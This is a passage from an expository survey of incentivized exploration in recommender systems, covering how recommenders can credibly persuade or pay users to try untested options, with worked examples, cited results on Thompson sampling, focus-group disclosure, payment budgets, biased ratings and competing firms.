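Both Kremer and colleagues and Slivkins give the condition for getting users to try B. When the values of A and B are independent, there must be some chance that A is worth less than B's prior average. The running example meets this condition because A may be worth 0.2. The condition is also sufficient, so whenever it holds, some policy will get B tried, although the wait may be long.

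If the options are related, the condition generalizes: some possible set of results from A must make B look better than A. This can fail even when A may turn out to be terrible. Suppose traffic slows two routes equally, and drivers believe that route B takes ten minutes longer on average for reasons unrelated to traffic. A slow trip on A then suggests a slow trip on B as well. No amount of data about A changes the expected difference, so the recommender can't use that data to persuade drivers to try B.

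*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) extends the condition to any number of independent options. Under mild technical assumptions, a recommender can get users to try a given option if and only if every other option has some chance of being worth less than the given option's prior average.

A designer can check this condition before building anything. If it fails, the choices are to pay users, test the option some other way, or give users new information about B from outside the system.

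### Building up recommendations for a new product

In Che and Hörner's model of newly released products, users choose between a new product, such as a film, and an alternative whose value is already known. Because the alternative can't turn out worse than expected, it can't make the film look better by comparison. The recommender therefore needs some evidence about the film that doesn't come from users it persuaded to watch, such as its own research or the reactions of fans who would have watched anyway.

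Their two-period example shows how this evidence limits exploration. Suppose a film is good with probability 0.4, a good film is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the viewer gives up 0.5 to watch it. Nobody would watch without advice. The company's reviewers recognize half of all good films and never mistake a bad one for good. They therefore approve the film with probability 0.2.

When the reviewers find nothing, the company can still spam some viewers by recommending the film anyway. If it spams half of them, a viewer hears a recommendation with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The probability that a viewer hears a recommendation and the film is good is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. A recommended film is therefore good half the time, which makes it just worth watching. If the reviewers recognized only a quarter of good films, the company could spam at most a third of viewers, and with no reviewers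 it couldn't spam any.

In the full model, users arrive continuously, and news about a good film may come at any moment. Right after the release, users know the company has had no time to learn anything, so they would not believe spam. As time passes, good news is more likely to have arrived, so the company can hide more spam among the genuine recommendations. But if no news has arrived, the company grows more pessimistic, and eventually another test is no longer worth the viewers' time. With the values in Che and Hörner's main illustration, their formulas imply that spam rises from zero to about 31 percent of users and then stops.

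A company that could order people to watch would send everyone from the start and stop at the same level of pessimism as a company that has to persuade them. The need for credibility therefore slows learning without changing how much evidence the company collects before it gives up. Better research speeds learning both by producing information directly and by making spam more believable, which produces further information. Che and Hörner cite the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes.

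Spamming a fraction of users requires private messages, because users who can see everyone's recommendations can tell which ones are spam. If recommendations are public, the company must address everyone at once, and it stays credible by starting the campaign at an unpredictable time.

In *Information Design for Social Learning on a Recommendation Platform*, Lyu (2024) studied a similar problem with more general feedback, which may be good or bad and need not be conclusive. The standard a product must meet to be recommended starts high, falls and then rises again. This agrees with the pattern of little spam, then more, then none.

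### Thompson sampling and the price of incentives

Most of these methods were designed specifically for incentivized exploration. Sellke and Slivkins found that *Thompson sampling*, an ordinary learning algorithm, can also be used for it. The algorithm draws a possible value for each option at random from its current beliefs and recommends the option with the highest draw. Its chance of recommending an option therefore equals the probability it assigns to that option being the best.

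Thompson sampling alone can fail to persuade users to explore. In the running example, the algorithm has observed A's value by the time the second user arrives, and it draws a value of 1 for B with probability 0.4. A draw of 1 is higher than A's value whether that is 0.2 or 0.8, and a draw of 0 is lower. The algorithm therefore recommends B with probability 0.4 whatever A is worth, and the user learns nothing about A from the recommendation. The user still expects 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, so takes A even when B is recommended.

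Sellke and Slivkins prove that if the options' values are independent and the algorithm starts with enough results for each option, the designer can run Thompson sampling unchanged and users do best to follow its recommendations. In the example, one try of each option is enough. In general, the number needed depends on users' beliefs and the number of options, but not on how many users will arrive.

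This result changes the *price of incentives*, Sellke and Slivkins's term for the performance a recommender loses because users must be willing to comply. In the earlier methods, it multiplied regret for as long as the system ran. With Thompson sampling, it is a one-time loss from collecting the initial data. The remaining question is how long that collection takes when users have to be persuaded to supply the data.

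Exploration takes longer when users hold strong beliefs. Suppose everyone in the running example gives A a 99 percent chance of being worth 0.8 and a 1 percent chance of being worth 0.2. The recommender now rarely has a genuine reason to recommend B to the second user, so it can add exploration with a probability of only 0.5 percent. At that rate, it would need about 200 users to guarantee that someone tries B.

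The recommender can explore more with each user. If an early trial shows that B is worth 1, all later recommendations of B are genuine, and this possibility makes a recommendation of B more credible to everyone who receives one. The recommender can explore with a probability of 0.9 percent on the third user and 1.1 percent on the fourth, and from then on the probability grows by a fifth with each user. It can guarantee a trial by the 20th user. Even if the chance that A disappoints were only 1 in 10,000, it could guarantee one by the 45th.

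Sellke and Slivkins designed an algorithm that exploits this effect when results vary. Its weakness is that growth depends on early trials succeeding, which they do 40 percent of the time in the example. If users were also nearly certain that B was mediocre, and were right, B would hardly ever beat A and exploration would gain credibility very slowly. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, for common types of beliefs, the time needed for exploration grows exponentially under any method as beliefs become firmer. The exception is when one option is familiar and all the others are new, because firm beliefs about the familiar option slow exploration much less. Many real cases are like this, such as comparing a standard drug with several experimental ones.

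The number of options can matter even more. A user will follow a recommendation only if they prefer the recommended option to every option that looked better at the start. Suppose ten options look better than an eleventh, and each has an independent, even chance of disappointing. All ten disappoint only once in 1,024 times, so a simple policy that relied on this event would rarely have a genuine reason to recommend the eleventh, and could hide very few tests of it among those recommendations. Mansour and colleagues found examples in which the loss from using their method grows exponentially with the number of options, and conjectured that this was unavoidable.

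Sellke and Slivkins show that the conjecture holds for some beliefs but not others. For any fixed collection of possible beliefs about the individual options, the worst-case time needed grows either exponentially with the number of options or only polynomially, meaning in proportion to some fixed power of that number. The growth is polynomial in typical cases, including the standard bell-curve model restricted to a fixed range.

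### Many related options

All these calculations treat each option separately. A real catalog has too many items for that approach, and a result for one item usually helps predict results for others. The linear model described earlier captures this because all options share the same unknown weights. Thompson sampling also works in this model after some initial data has been collected, but a 2023 result showed that collecting it can take a number of users that grows exponentially with *d*, the number of features that describe each option.

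*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) shows that whether a recommender can honestly get users to explore depends on the shape of the set of options. If the options are the corners of a solid with flat sides, a small amount of new information usually leaves the best option unchanged, so the recommender has no honest reason to suggest anything new. If the options fill a ball, every bit of information changes the best option slightly, and the recommender can use these small changes to explore.

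Suppose a recommender knows the weight of one feature but not of a second. It begins with an option that contains only a trace of the second feature. Subtracting the first feature's contribution from the result leaves a faint signal of whether the second weight is positive or negative. The best option given that signal contains about twice as much of the second feature, which produces a clearer signal, and so on. If the trace starts at a thousandth of full strength, about ten doublings bring it to full strength.

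Every step is incentive-compatible because the recommended option is the best one given a summary of the data. The recommender has other data outside that summary, but the user can't see them. Likewise, in the running example, a user who hears "B" knows only the odds that A was bad or good, and given those odds, B is as good as A.

With this method, the number of users needed for the initial data grows polynomially with *d*. The improvement is large in theory, but the guarantee is still far from practical. With the other quantities fixed, the bound grows with roughly the ninth power of *d*, so doubling the number of features multiplies it by about 500. The ball is also an awkward model of a catalog, because users choose from a finite list of films or restaurants, and the shape formed by a finite set of options has corners, while a ball is smooth. Schiffer and Sellke expect their approach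 to extend to other smooth shapes, which might suit choices that vary continuously, such as the mix of ingredients in a product.

*Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates* (2026) considers users who differ from one another in ways the recommender cannot predict in advance. Its algorithm first collects data using only recommendations that are credible to the person receiving them, then concentrates on the most uncertain options. A larger "persuasion budget" speeds up learning, but each increase helps less than the one before.

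Another practical obstacle is that the recommender needs accurate information about what users believe. If users in the running example thought A had a 60 percent chance of being worth 0.8, rather than a 50 percent chance, the policy that explores half the time would fail, and the recommender could explore at most a third of the time. Mansour and colleagues designed a version of their method that needs only rough knowledge of users' beliefs and lets those beliefs differ somewhat from person to person. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) presents a method that needs no knowledge of users' prior beliefs, but its guarantee is weaker. If everyone else follows the recommendations, a user can gain at most a small amount by ignoring them.

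## Checking whether real users would follow the recommendations

Under the policies described so far, the recommender keeps the first user's result secret, and the second user has to work out that "B" is still good advice. This assumes that users share the recommender's beliefs about the odds, know its policy, trust it to keep to that policy, hear nothing from anyone else, reason correctly about probabilities, and follow the advice even when A and B look equally good.

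In the running example, the recommender suggests B to the second user whenever A is worth 0.2, and half the time when A is worth 0.8. If any of the assumptions fails, the second user may refuse the suggestion.

| Assumption | One way it can fail | Response to "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | The user gives A a 60 percent chance of being worth 0.8 | Expects 0.46 from A and 0.4 from B, so refuses |
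| Known and binding policy | The user suspects that the recommender always suggests B | Expects 0.5 from A, so refuses |
| No outside information | A friend has told the user that A is worth 0.8 | Refuses |
| Exact reasoning | The user doesn't realize that "B" is a sign that A may be bad | Expects 0.5 from A, so refuses |
| Compliance when indifferent | The user wants some advantage before giving up A | Refuses |

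Exploring slightly less often fixes the last problem if users want only a slight advantage, but some want a larger one. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, by Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, gives the example of drivers who won't leave their usual route to save one minute. If the second user will switch to B only for an average advantage of at least 0.05, the recommender can explore one time in three instead of one in two. If the user wants at least 0.2, the recommender can't explore at all when A is worth 0.8.

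Getting users to trust the policy is harder, because each user sees only one recommendation and can't check how often the recommender explores. A recommender that cares about total welfare has little reason to cheat, since sending the second user to B every time would reduce total regret by only 0.02. A seller who earns a commission on B has much more to gain from cheating.

### When users have heard something elsewhere

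Chakarov and colleagues use three examples to show the effect of outside information. In each, A's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and B has the same odds as in the running example.

In the first example, users know only what the recommender tells them. It sends the second user to B whenever A is worth less than 0.799. In those cases A is worth 0.3995 on average, just under B's 0.4, so the user follows the advice. If A is worth more than 0.799, the third user tests B, and everyone from the fourth user on gets the better option.

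In the second example, each user has a 50 percent chance of seeing all earlier results, and the recommender knows who has seen them. It gives informed users whatever looks best on the data and runs its exploration policy only on the others. Exploration still succeeds, but all the deliberate testing now falls on the users who know least. In the running example, an informed second user gets 0.6 on average and an uninformed one gets 0.5. Informed users sometimes try B, but only when A has turned out badly and B has the better expected result for them. They also see what the uninformed users discover. Whether it is fair to divide the testing this way is a separate question.

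In the third example, the recommender can't tell which users are informed. This is more realistic, since drivers listen to traffic reports on the radio and diners talk to their friends. A recommendation is now incentive-compatible only if following it is the best choice for everyone who might receive it. If A is worth 0.6, an informed user will refuse B, so the recommender can suggest only A. Whenever A is worth more than 0.4, the recommender never learns about B. In 24 percent of all cases, A is worth more than 0.4 but B is better, so every user misses the better option.

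However, this failure comes from requiring the advice to suit every user. A recommender that suggests B anyway will soon reach an uninformed user who accepts. Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that users avoid *dominated* options, which is a weaker assumption than obedience. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good in every situation consistent with what the user knows, and better in at least one. Users may choose any option that isn't dominated, for any reason.

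Under this assumption, informed users reject B when they know A is better, and uninformed users accept it. Since half the users are uninformed, it takes two exploratory suggestions on average to get one accepted. If only one user in fifty were uninformed, it would take fifty. The uninformed users do the exploring, as in the second example, but here the recommender doesn't pick them. If everyone sees all the results, no message can help, because this is full disclosure again.

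The weaker assumption can also allow too much. Suppose one of two new restaurants is worth 0.5 and the other is worth nothing, and users have no idea which is which. A familiar third restaurant is known to be worth 0.25. Neither new restaurant is sure to be at least as good as the familiar one, so users who always choose the familiar one are behaving reasonably under this assumption. The recommender therefore can't guarantee that anyone will ever find the better new restaurant. If users would follow any reasonable recommendation, trying one new restaurant would be enough to identify the better one.

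### When users have different beliefs

A recommender that doesn't know what users believe may still persuade them to follow its recommendations if they are unsure of their place in the queue. Suppose it always recommends B to the second user and the better option to everyone after her. A user who knows she is second will refuse, since she expects 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B.

Now suppose she knows only that she is somewhere between second and hundredth. If she is second, she loses 0.1 on average by following the advice. If she is later, she hears "B" only if B has proved to be worth 1, and she then gains 0.5 on average by following it. There are 98 later places, so she should follow the advice.

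She should do so even if she is much more pessimistic about B than the recommender. If she gives B a probability *p* of being worth 1, following the advice is worthwhile when

(*p* − 0.5) + 98 × 0.5*p* ≥ 0,

which means that *p* must be at least 0.01. The recommender doesn't need to know *p*, only that she does not consider B almost hopeless. If she knew that she was either second or third, *p* would have to be at least one third. The less she knows about her place, the less her opinion of B matters.

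*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, by Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, extends this idea to options whose results vary and whose values may slowly change. It uses *swap regret*, which measures, for each option, how much better the users who were recommended it would have done if they had all switched to some other option. Some learning algorithms keep swap regret low for every possible sequence of results, so it is also low on average under any beliefs a user might hold.

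If a user thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, her expected regret is the average over all positions, so it is low whenever that average is low. If the users who were told "B" would not have done better on average by switching to another option, she can't expect to gain by refusing "B" when she hears it.

Users can know roughly where they come in the order of arrival. Earlier methods work even if customer number 113,495 knows that exact number, but Ramalingam and colleagues' method requires the customer to be unsure of it by about 500 places in either direction. In general, the range of possible places must be longer than roughly the square root of the total number of users, or more than 1,000 places for a million users. Users may know the time and date, as long as they don't know exactly how many people came before them.

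The guarantee is only approximate because any algorithm that learns has some regret. Suppose the average regret over a user's range of places is 0.01, and the recommender suggests B to 5 percent of the users there. In the worst case, all the regret comes from those suggestions, so each user who follows one loses 0.2 on average. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that users believe each option has a real chance of being clearly the best, because a good algorithm will then recommend it fairly often. The guarantee is weakest for options that users think are unlikely to be the best, which are the ones users most need to be persuaded to try.

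A website can also accidentally remove the necessary uncertainty. If it shows that a hotel has three reviews, users know that few guests have reported on it. Whatever users believed beforehand, the one who is actually second still loses 0.1 on average.

### Showing users real but partial results

All these methods require users to interpret a message, which can take considerable skill. In one of Chakarov and colleagues' constructions, A is worth exactly 0.5 and B may be worth anything from 0 to 1. The first user may pick either one. The recommender then sends the second user a number, which is B's true value if the first user tried B, or a random number between 0.5 and 1 if the first user tried A. A number above 0.5 therefore means either that B is that good or that nobody has tried it, in which case B's expected value is still 0.5. Choosing B is then reasonable, but a user who mistook the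 number for a real rating would be misled.

Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, object that users must either take incentive compatibility on faith or verify it themselves, which usually requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm. Users may also dislike advice without evidence, or the possibility of being singled out for a test. The alternative is to show each user the actual choices and results of some earlier users. The March 2026 revision places more emphasis on transparency in presenting this approach.

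Two rules let users take the results they see at face value. The recommender sets whose results each user will see before anyone arrives, so it can't pick favorable ones. Anyone who sees another user's result also sees everything that user saw, so they don't have to guess what information was behind that user's choice.

The simplest version divides the first users into many small focus groups. Each user sees only the earlier results from their own group, and once the groups finish, all later users see the results from every group. Suppose restaurant A pleases 60 percent of diners, and diners judge each restaurant by the average of the results they see. They assume an untested restaurant has a 50 percent chance of pleasing them, and they choose A in a tie. With a hundred groups of two, the first diner in each group goes to A. In about 40 groups that diner has a bad meal, so the second diner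 tries B.

The method needs results to vary by luck, so it fails in the running example, where they don't. If A is worth 0.8, every group finds that it is worth 0.8, and nobody tries B.

Focus groups also do the same amount of testing whether the options are almost equal or very different. As a result, regret grows as fast as with Kremer and colleagues' simpler method, to about 10,000 for a million users, again ignoring constants. Immorlica and colleagues improve on this by adding a middle layer of users who each see the results of several focus groups. If one option is much better, these users can all tell, and they choose it. If the options are close, some users see results that happen to favor A and others see results that favor B, so both options get more testing. This reduces the estimated regret for a million users to about 2,700, and further layers reduce it to about 1,000.

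These savings are theoretical for now. With the constants used in the proof for three layers, a service expecting a million users would run out of users before completing the first layer. The simple version is more practical. Immorlica and colleagues show that it still works when friends and relatives share their experiences, as long as each group has only a few such contacts and different groups don't have the same ones.

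Other leaks are much more damaging. If the first few users are celebrities whose experiences everyone hears about, the groups are no longer independent and may all settle on the worse option. Delayed reviews cause a different problem, because the first several users in a group may all take the familiar option before seeing one another's results. The next user then sees strong evidence that the familiar option is decent, so the alternative no longer looks worth trying.

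Immorlica and colleagues also simulated focus groups choosing between two options, up to 100,000 times for each setting. They assumed that users were biased toward one option, and compared the groups with an algorithm that could assign half the users to each option. Fairly small groups worked best. The loss was acceptable when a few results were enough to override users' first impressions, but grew quickly when users needed more. Stubborn users are a problem for this method, as they are for secret recommendations. Users must still trust the company to choose the reviews in advance.

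### Users who can never be persuaded

Users also differ in what they want. Suppose some people live next door to A, which adds 0.25 to its value for them. A is then worth at least 0.45 to them, which is always more than B's average, so they won't follow a recommendation to try an untested B.

Other users can solve this. If the recommender persuades someone who lives further away to test B and it turns out to be worth 1, the neighbors will follow a recommendation of B when A is worth only 0.45 to them. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019) prove in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* that when the recommender knows each user's type, adding types never reduces the set of options that a given type can be persuaded to try, and may enlarge it. Even so, it may never be possible to persuade some types to try certain options. The fair standard for a recommender is therefore the best option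 that each type can be persuaded to take, which may be worse than the best option available.

If the recommender doesn't know users' types, differences among them can prevent learning altogether. In an example adapted from Immorlica and colleagues, an old café and a new one share a kitchen that is equally likely to be good at vegetarian dishes or at meat dishes. Half the diners are vegetarians and half eat meat. Diners whose food the kitchen does well get a value of 3 at the old café and 4 at the new one, while the others get 2 at the old café and 0 at the new one. At first everyone prefers the old café, because its expected value is 2.5, compared with 2 for the new one.

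If the recommender's data show that a vegetarian got 3 at the old café, it can send later vegetarians to the new one and keep meat-eaters at the old one. If the data include only the 3, they don't show which food the old café does well, because half the diners get 3 either way. The recommender can then never persuade anyone to try the new café. If all the diners were vegetarians, a single visit would be enough to show which food the old café does well.

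If the recommender asks diners about their tastes after the visit, they have no reason to lie, because they already have their recommendation. The recommender guesses each diner's type in advance and learns only from correct guesses, so with ten types exploration takes about ten times as long. Knowing who supplied a rating also helps when the people who leave ratings aren't typical of the wider audience. In Microsoft's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they’d really rather exploit)*, Slivkins notes that the people who rate a new Steven Seagal film are mainly a small group of fans.

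### What people do in experiments

Few studies have directly tested whether people follow exploratory recommendations. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) lists five laboratory studies of persuasion in general and calls the evidence from outside the laboratory sparse.

The closest test is an online experiment with 2,600 people, reported by Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) in *For the ‘Greater Good’*. Participants received a recommendation that revealed only part of the available information in order to raise the group's welfare. The researchers designed this policy to withstand well-known departures from self-interest, risk neutrality and correct reasoning about probabilities, but it did no better than giving people all the information. If real users respond as these participants did, a company that withholds results gives up transparency without making its users better off as a group.

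*How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) partly supports the theory, although it concerns buying and selling in language-based games. The seller recommended every high-quality item and a randomly assigned share of the low-quality ones. In one set of games, recommending everything instead of only the good items raised purchases from 61.3 to 80.7 percent of rounds, about half the predicted increase. In another set, where the theory predicted a fall, it lowered purchases by 6.7 percentage points. The theory correctly predicted the direction of both changes but overestimated how far buyers would go along with the seller, and a recommender that explores right up to the theoretical limit leaves no room for such an error.

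People may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to this theory. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) designed a field experiment on a film recommendation site to separate two of them. People may learn from a recommendation that a film suits them, or it may bring to mind a film they hadn't considered. A reminder can get someone to try an option without thinking about the recommender's motives, but it won't have that effect on a driver who already knows both routes.

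*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) tested route recommendations on one person at a time among simulated drivers. Participants saw a recommended route, forecasts of travel times, and earlier participants' ratings of the advice. Users might rely on such ratings instead of trusting the policy blindly. The ratings could also make exploration harder, because drivers who lose time testing a route will probably rate the advice badly.

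The tests on video platforms described earlier show that people will watch exploratory videos, but this is weak evidence that they would follow recommendations when the stakes are higher. The platform puts the video in front of them, and a bad one wastes only a few seconds. Most viewers also don't know how the recommender works, whereas the theory assumes that users know its policy and still follow its advice. A company could test this assumption by explaining its policy to a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users accept exploratory recommendations. If acceptance is much lower in the informed group, the others were following the advice only because they didn't know how the recommender chose it.

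## Paying users to explore, and what exploration costs the platform

A platform that can't rely on users to follow its advice can pay them to try untested options. In the running example, a second user who knows that A is worth 0.8 expects only 0.4 from B, so a payment of 0.4 makes the two equally attractive. The recommender can then disclose everything it knows and needs to pay only when A has turned out to be worth 0.8, which happens half the time, so the average cost is 0.2. The payments reduce average regret over a hundred users from 4.22 to 0.5.

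The platform may well be able to afford this, because it recovers the 0.4 if it earns a little over 5 percent of the later users' average total gain of 7.84, for example because satisfied users come back more often.

### An accepted payment may not cover the loss

Hiding results makes exploration cheaper for the platform. A second user who has seen no results expects 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, so will try B for a payment of 0.1. This works only if the recommender makes the same offer regardless of A's actual value. If it offered money only when A was worth 0.8, a user who knew the policy would learn A's value from the offer and ask for 0.4.

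Suppose the recommender always offers 0.1 and the user accepts. If A is worth 0.2, the user gains 0.2 on average by switching to B, or 0.3 with the payment. If A is worth 0.8, the user loses 0.4 on average, or 0.3 after the payment. These cases balance, so accepting is reasonable if the user doesn't know which case applies. But when A is worth 0.8, the payment covers only a quarter of the expected loss, and the recommender has this information when it makes the offer.

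The table shows what a second user who tries B gets when A is worth 0.8.

| Arrangement | Average payment | Average result with payment | Compared with taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results hidden, no payment | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Results hidden, 0.1 for trying B | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Results shown, 0.4 for trying B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Results shown, refund of 0.8 if B is worthless | 0.48 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

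A payment of 0.4 covers the loss only on average. If B proves worthless, the user ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.8. The refund costs slightly more, but it leaves no explorer worse off than with A. However, users may falsely report a failure to get the money.

Some theoretical results suggest that a platform can get users to explore for very little money, but these results concern only whether users will accept untested options. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) describes a recommender that gets nearly optimal results with any budget, however small, although a smaller budget requires more users. If the budget is close to zero, the platform can cover almost none of the explorers' losses.

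*Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) compares the cost of paying users to explore when the recommender can hide results and when it can't. If it can, it only has to pay users for the initial data that Thompson sampling needs, so the total cost doesn't grow with the number of users. In earlier work on similar problems without hidden information, the upper bound on total payments grew with roughly the square root of the number of users. The models differ in other ways, but much of the saving comes from users not knowing what they give up.

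### How much value a budget can buy

In *Incentivizing Exploration* (2014), Frazier, Kempe and colleagues worked out how much a recommender can achieve with a given budget. In their model, everyone sees all earlier results, and each user picks the option with the highest expected value plus payment. Later users count for less, with each user weighted γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, an endless line of users counts as much as ten users at full weight.

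Let OPT be the total value the recommender could achieve if it chose for the users. It may spend a fraction *b* of OPT on payments, and it wants to guarantee users a fraction ρ of OPT, not counting the payments. It can do this for every possible set of options if

√*b* + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

If the left side is smaller than the right, no method can guarantee it. The best possible guarantee is therefore ρ = 1 − (√γ − √*b*)², for budgets up to γ. When γ is 0.9, this gives the following values.

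| Budget, as a share of OPT | Guaranteed value, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

Paying users the first 1 percent of OPT raises the guarantee by 18 percentage points, but the last 10 points cost another 50 percent of OPT. A platform that wants perfect exploration may have to pay users most of the value it creates.

*Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) restates the model and describes its hardest problems, called "diamonds in the rough". Suppose a familiar option is worth 4 to every user, and there is an endless supply of new options, of which one in a million is worth a million and the rest are worth nothing. A new option is worth 1 on average to the person who tries it, so that person needs a payment of 3 to try it. Since everyone can keep using a good find, each trial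 is worth about 10 in total.

If all users together count as much as ten present users, constant exploration produces about 100, and no exploration produces 40. A budget of 10 pays for a third of the users to explore. Those users produce 33 and the rest produce 27, for a total of 60, the amount the formula guarantees for a 10 percent budget.

To achieve the guarantee, the recommender decides at random, for each user, whether to pay for a trial or let the user choose freely. Later users count for less, so if the recommender pays one user in three, the value of a result falls by a quarter on average between one paid trial and the next. The recommender therefore follows the plan that would be best if each user counted 75 percent as much as the one before.

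The formula can greatly overstate the cost in an ordinary problem because it has to hold for the worst possible set of options. In the running example, the average payment of 0.2 removes nearly all the avoidable regret, and it is less than 0.3 percent of 70, the most that a hundred users could get.

### Users with different tastes or better information

Differences in taste reduce how much a platform must pay users to explore, because some users will try each option without payment. Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, assume that every option is the favorite of at least a share *p* of users. Their recommender pays only for options that few people have tried and that the next user is unlikely to choose without payment. The upper bound on total payments then doesn't grow with the number of users.

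That limit can still be enormous because it contains the factor e^(2/*p*), which is about 55 if each option is the favorite of half the users and about 485 million if each is the favorite of a tenth. A much smaller factor replaces it if the recommender is given *p* or if users fall into a limited number of types.

Platforms don't always need to pay users to explore. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) reports that a greedy recommender without payments did well on real data, though it did consistently worse than paid exploration on some artificial data.

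Setting payments is harder when users have information the recommender lacks. A diner may know how difficult parking is at each restaurant, while the platform has only ratings. The platform can't tell which restaurant the diner prefers, or how much money would change the diner's mind. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandits under Information Gap*, solve this by overpaying. The recommender offers four times the margin of error in its own estimate for the option to be tested. They prove that the user's margin of error is never larger than the recommender's, which ensures that the offer is high enough. The payments shrink as data accumulate and the recommender's margin of error falls.

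The limits on regret and total payment both grow with the number of features the recommender needs to describe the options. Suppose diners judge restaurants by five features, but the platform can only tell a hundred restaurants apart by name. It then needs a hundred features, one for each restaurant, and both limits are twenty times higher than if it could see the five features diners use.

### Ratings biased by the payment

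Platforms seldom pay users specifically to explore, perhaps because they can't easily check that a paid user tried the option and reported honestly. Research on these payments mostly uses hypothetical examples, such as coupons for restaurants with few reviews or discounts on little-known cameras. Steele (2015), in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds*, also gives the example of birdwatchers who collect data for Cornell University but may go only where they expect many sightings.

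Even honest users may rate an option more generously when they are paid to try it. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites industry studies in which customers with discounts or coupons gave higher ratings. If payment inflates the ratings of a poor option, users may keep choosing it after the payments stop.

For example, suppose B could also turn out to be worth 0.7, and each unit of payment adds half a unit to a rating. A user paid 0.4 would rate B at 0.9, and later users would wrongly prefer it to an A worth 0.8. But these later users would be unpaid, so they would rate B at 0.7. After two such ratings, B's average would be about 0.77, and users would return to A.

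Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of correction works in general if the bias is at most proportional to the payment. One method they analyze adds a bonus to each option's average rating, with larger bonuses for options that have fewer ratings, and recommends the option with the highest total. The payment equals the gap between that option's average rating and the best average. It can't exceed the bonus, because the bonus was large enough to close the gap. As ratings accumulate, the bonus shrinks, so the payment and the bias shrink too.

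If each unit of payment can raise a rating by up to one unit, the leading term of the upper bound on regret is four times as large as it would be without this bias, and the leading term of the bound on payments is twice as large. Both bounds still grow only logarithmically with the number of users. The proof depends on payments that shrink, so it doesn't cover a platform that offers the same coupon for every trial.

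*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to an unlimited number of options. It describes each option by *d* numbers and assumes that similar options have similar values. The recommender picks an evenly spaced sample of options, then explores and pays users within that sample. For a million users, the upper bounds on regret and on total payment are each about 10,000 if *d* is 1 and about 63,000 if *d* is 3, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

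Regret and payments depend heavily on how many options are in the sample. In simulations with *d* equal to 1 and 20,000 users, a sample of 17 options produced regret of 223 and payments of 45. With only 3 options, regret rose to 2,774 because the sample missed the best ones. With 100,000 options, regret was 6,663 and payments were 3,822 because the recommender kept paying people to try options that were almost identical.

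The table gives the bounds for *T* users and *N* options. O notation leaves out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic ones. The recommender needs *d*ᵥ features, and the users need *d*ₓ.

| Situation | Regret | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payments bias ratings | O(log *T*) | O(log *T*) |
| Users differ in taste | O(*N*e^(2/*p*) + *N* log³ *T*) | O(*N*²e^(2/*p*)) |
| Users and recommender have the same information | O(*d*ₓ√*T* log *T*) | O(*d*ₓ√*T* log *T*) |
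| Users know more than the recommender | O(*d*ᵥ√*T* log *T*) | O(*d*ᵥ√*T* log *T*) |
| Unlimited options, biased ratings | Õ(*T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2))) | Õ(*T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2))) |

In each case, the average regret and average payment per user both approach zero as more users arrive, but an individual explorer may still lose a lot.

### Losing users to a rival

Even if a platform doesn't pay users to explore, exploration may drive away those who are dissatisfied. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two firms that offer the same options. Each user picks one firm, and each firm learns only from its own users. The firms try to attract as many users as possible, competing on quality rather than price.

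In the running example, suppose each firm has served one user, who took A. A greedy firm can offer its next user 0.6 on average, while a firm that will use its next user to test B can offer only 0.4. If users know this and always choose the better offer, the exploring firm never gets another user, even though a single test would have let it offer everyone afterwards an average of 0.7. The greedy firm can never offer more than 0.66. Aridor and colleagues prove that when users always choose the better offer, each firm does best to be greedy whatever its rival does.

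The result changes if a few users pick a firm without comparing. If one user in ten picks at random, the exploring firm gets one user in twenty and soon completes its test. It then attracts everyone who compares. Aridor and colleagues show more generally that a sufficiently better algorithm wins in the long run under these conditions, and wins more easily if users' choices respond gradually to differences in quality. In the example, though, the user who gets the untested option is one who didn't compare the firms.

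The exploring firm could also pay the next user slightly more than 0.4 to try B whenever A has proved to be worth 0.8. Its average offer would then just exceed the greedy firm's 0.6. Competition would thus force the exploring firm to cover the user's whole expected loss from trying B. This protection depends on users knowing how both firms treat them.

In their simulations, Aridor and colleagues assumed that users know only each firm's reputation, measured by its last 100 results. The firms chose among ten options. Each firm first served some users without competition, and then the firms competed for 2,000 users. The table shows the average market share of a firm using Thompson sampling against a greedy rival.

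| Chance that an option gives a good result | 20 earlier users | 250 earlier users | 500 earlier users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Anywhere from 25 to 75 percent | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| 70 percent for one option, 50 percent for the rest | 68% | 62% | 65% |

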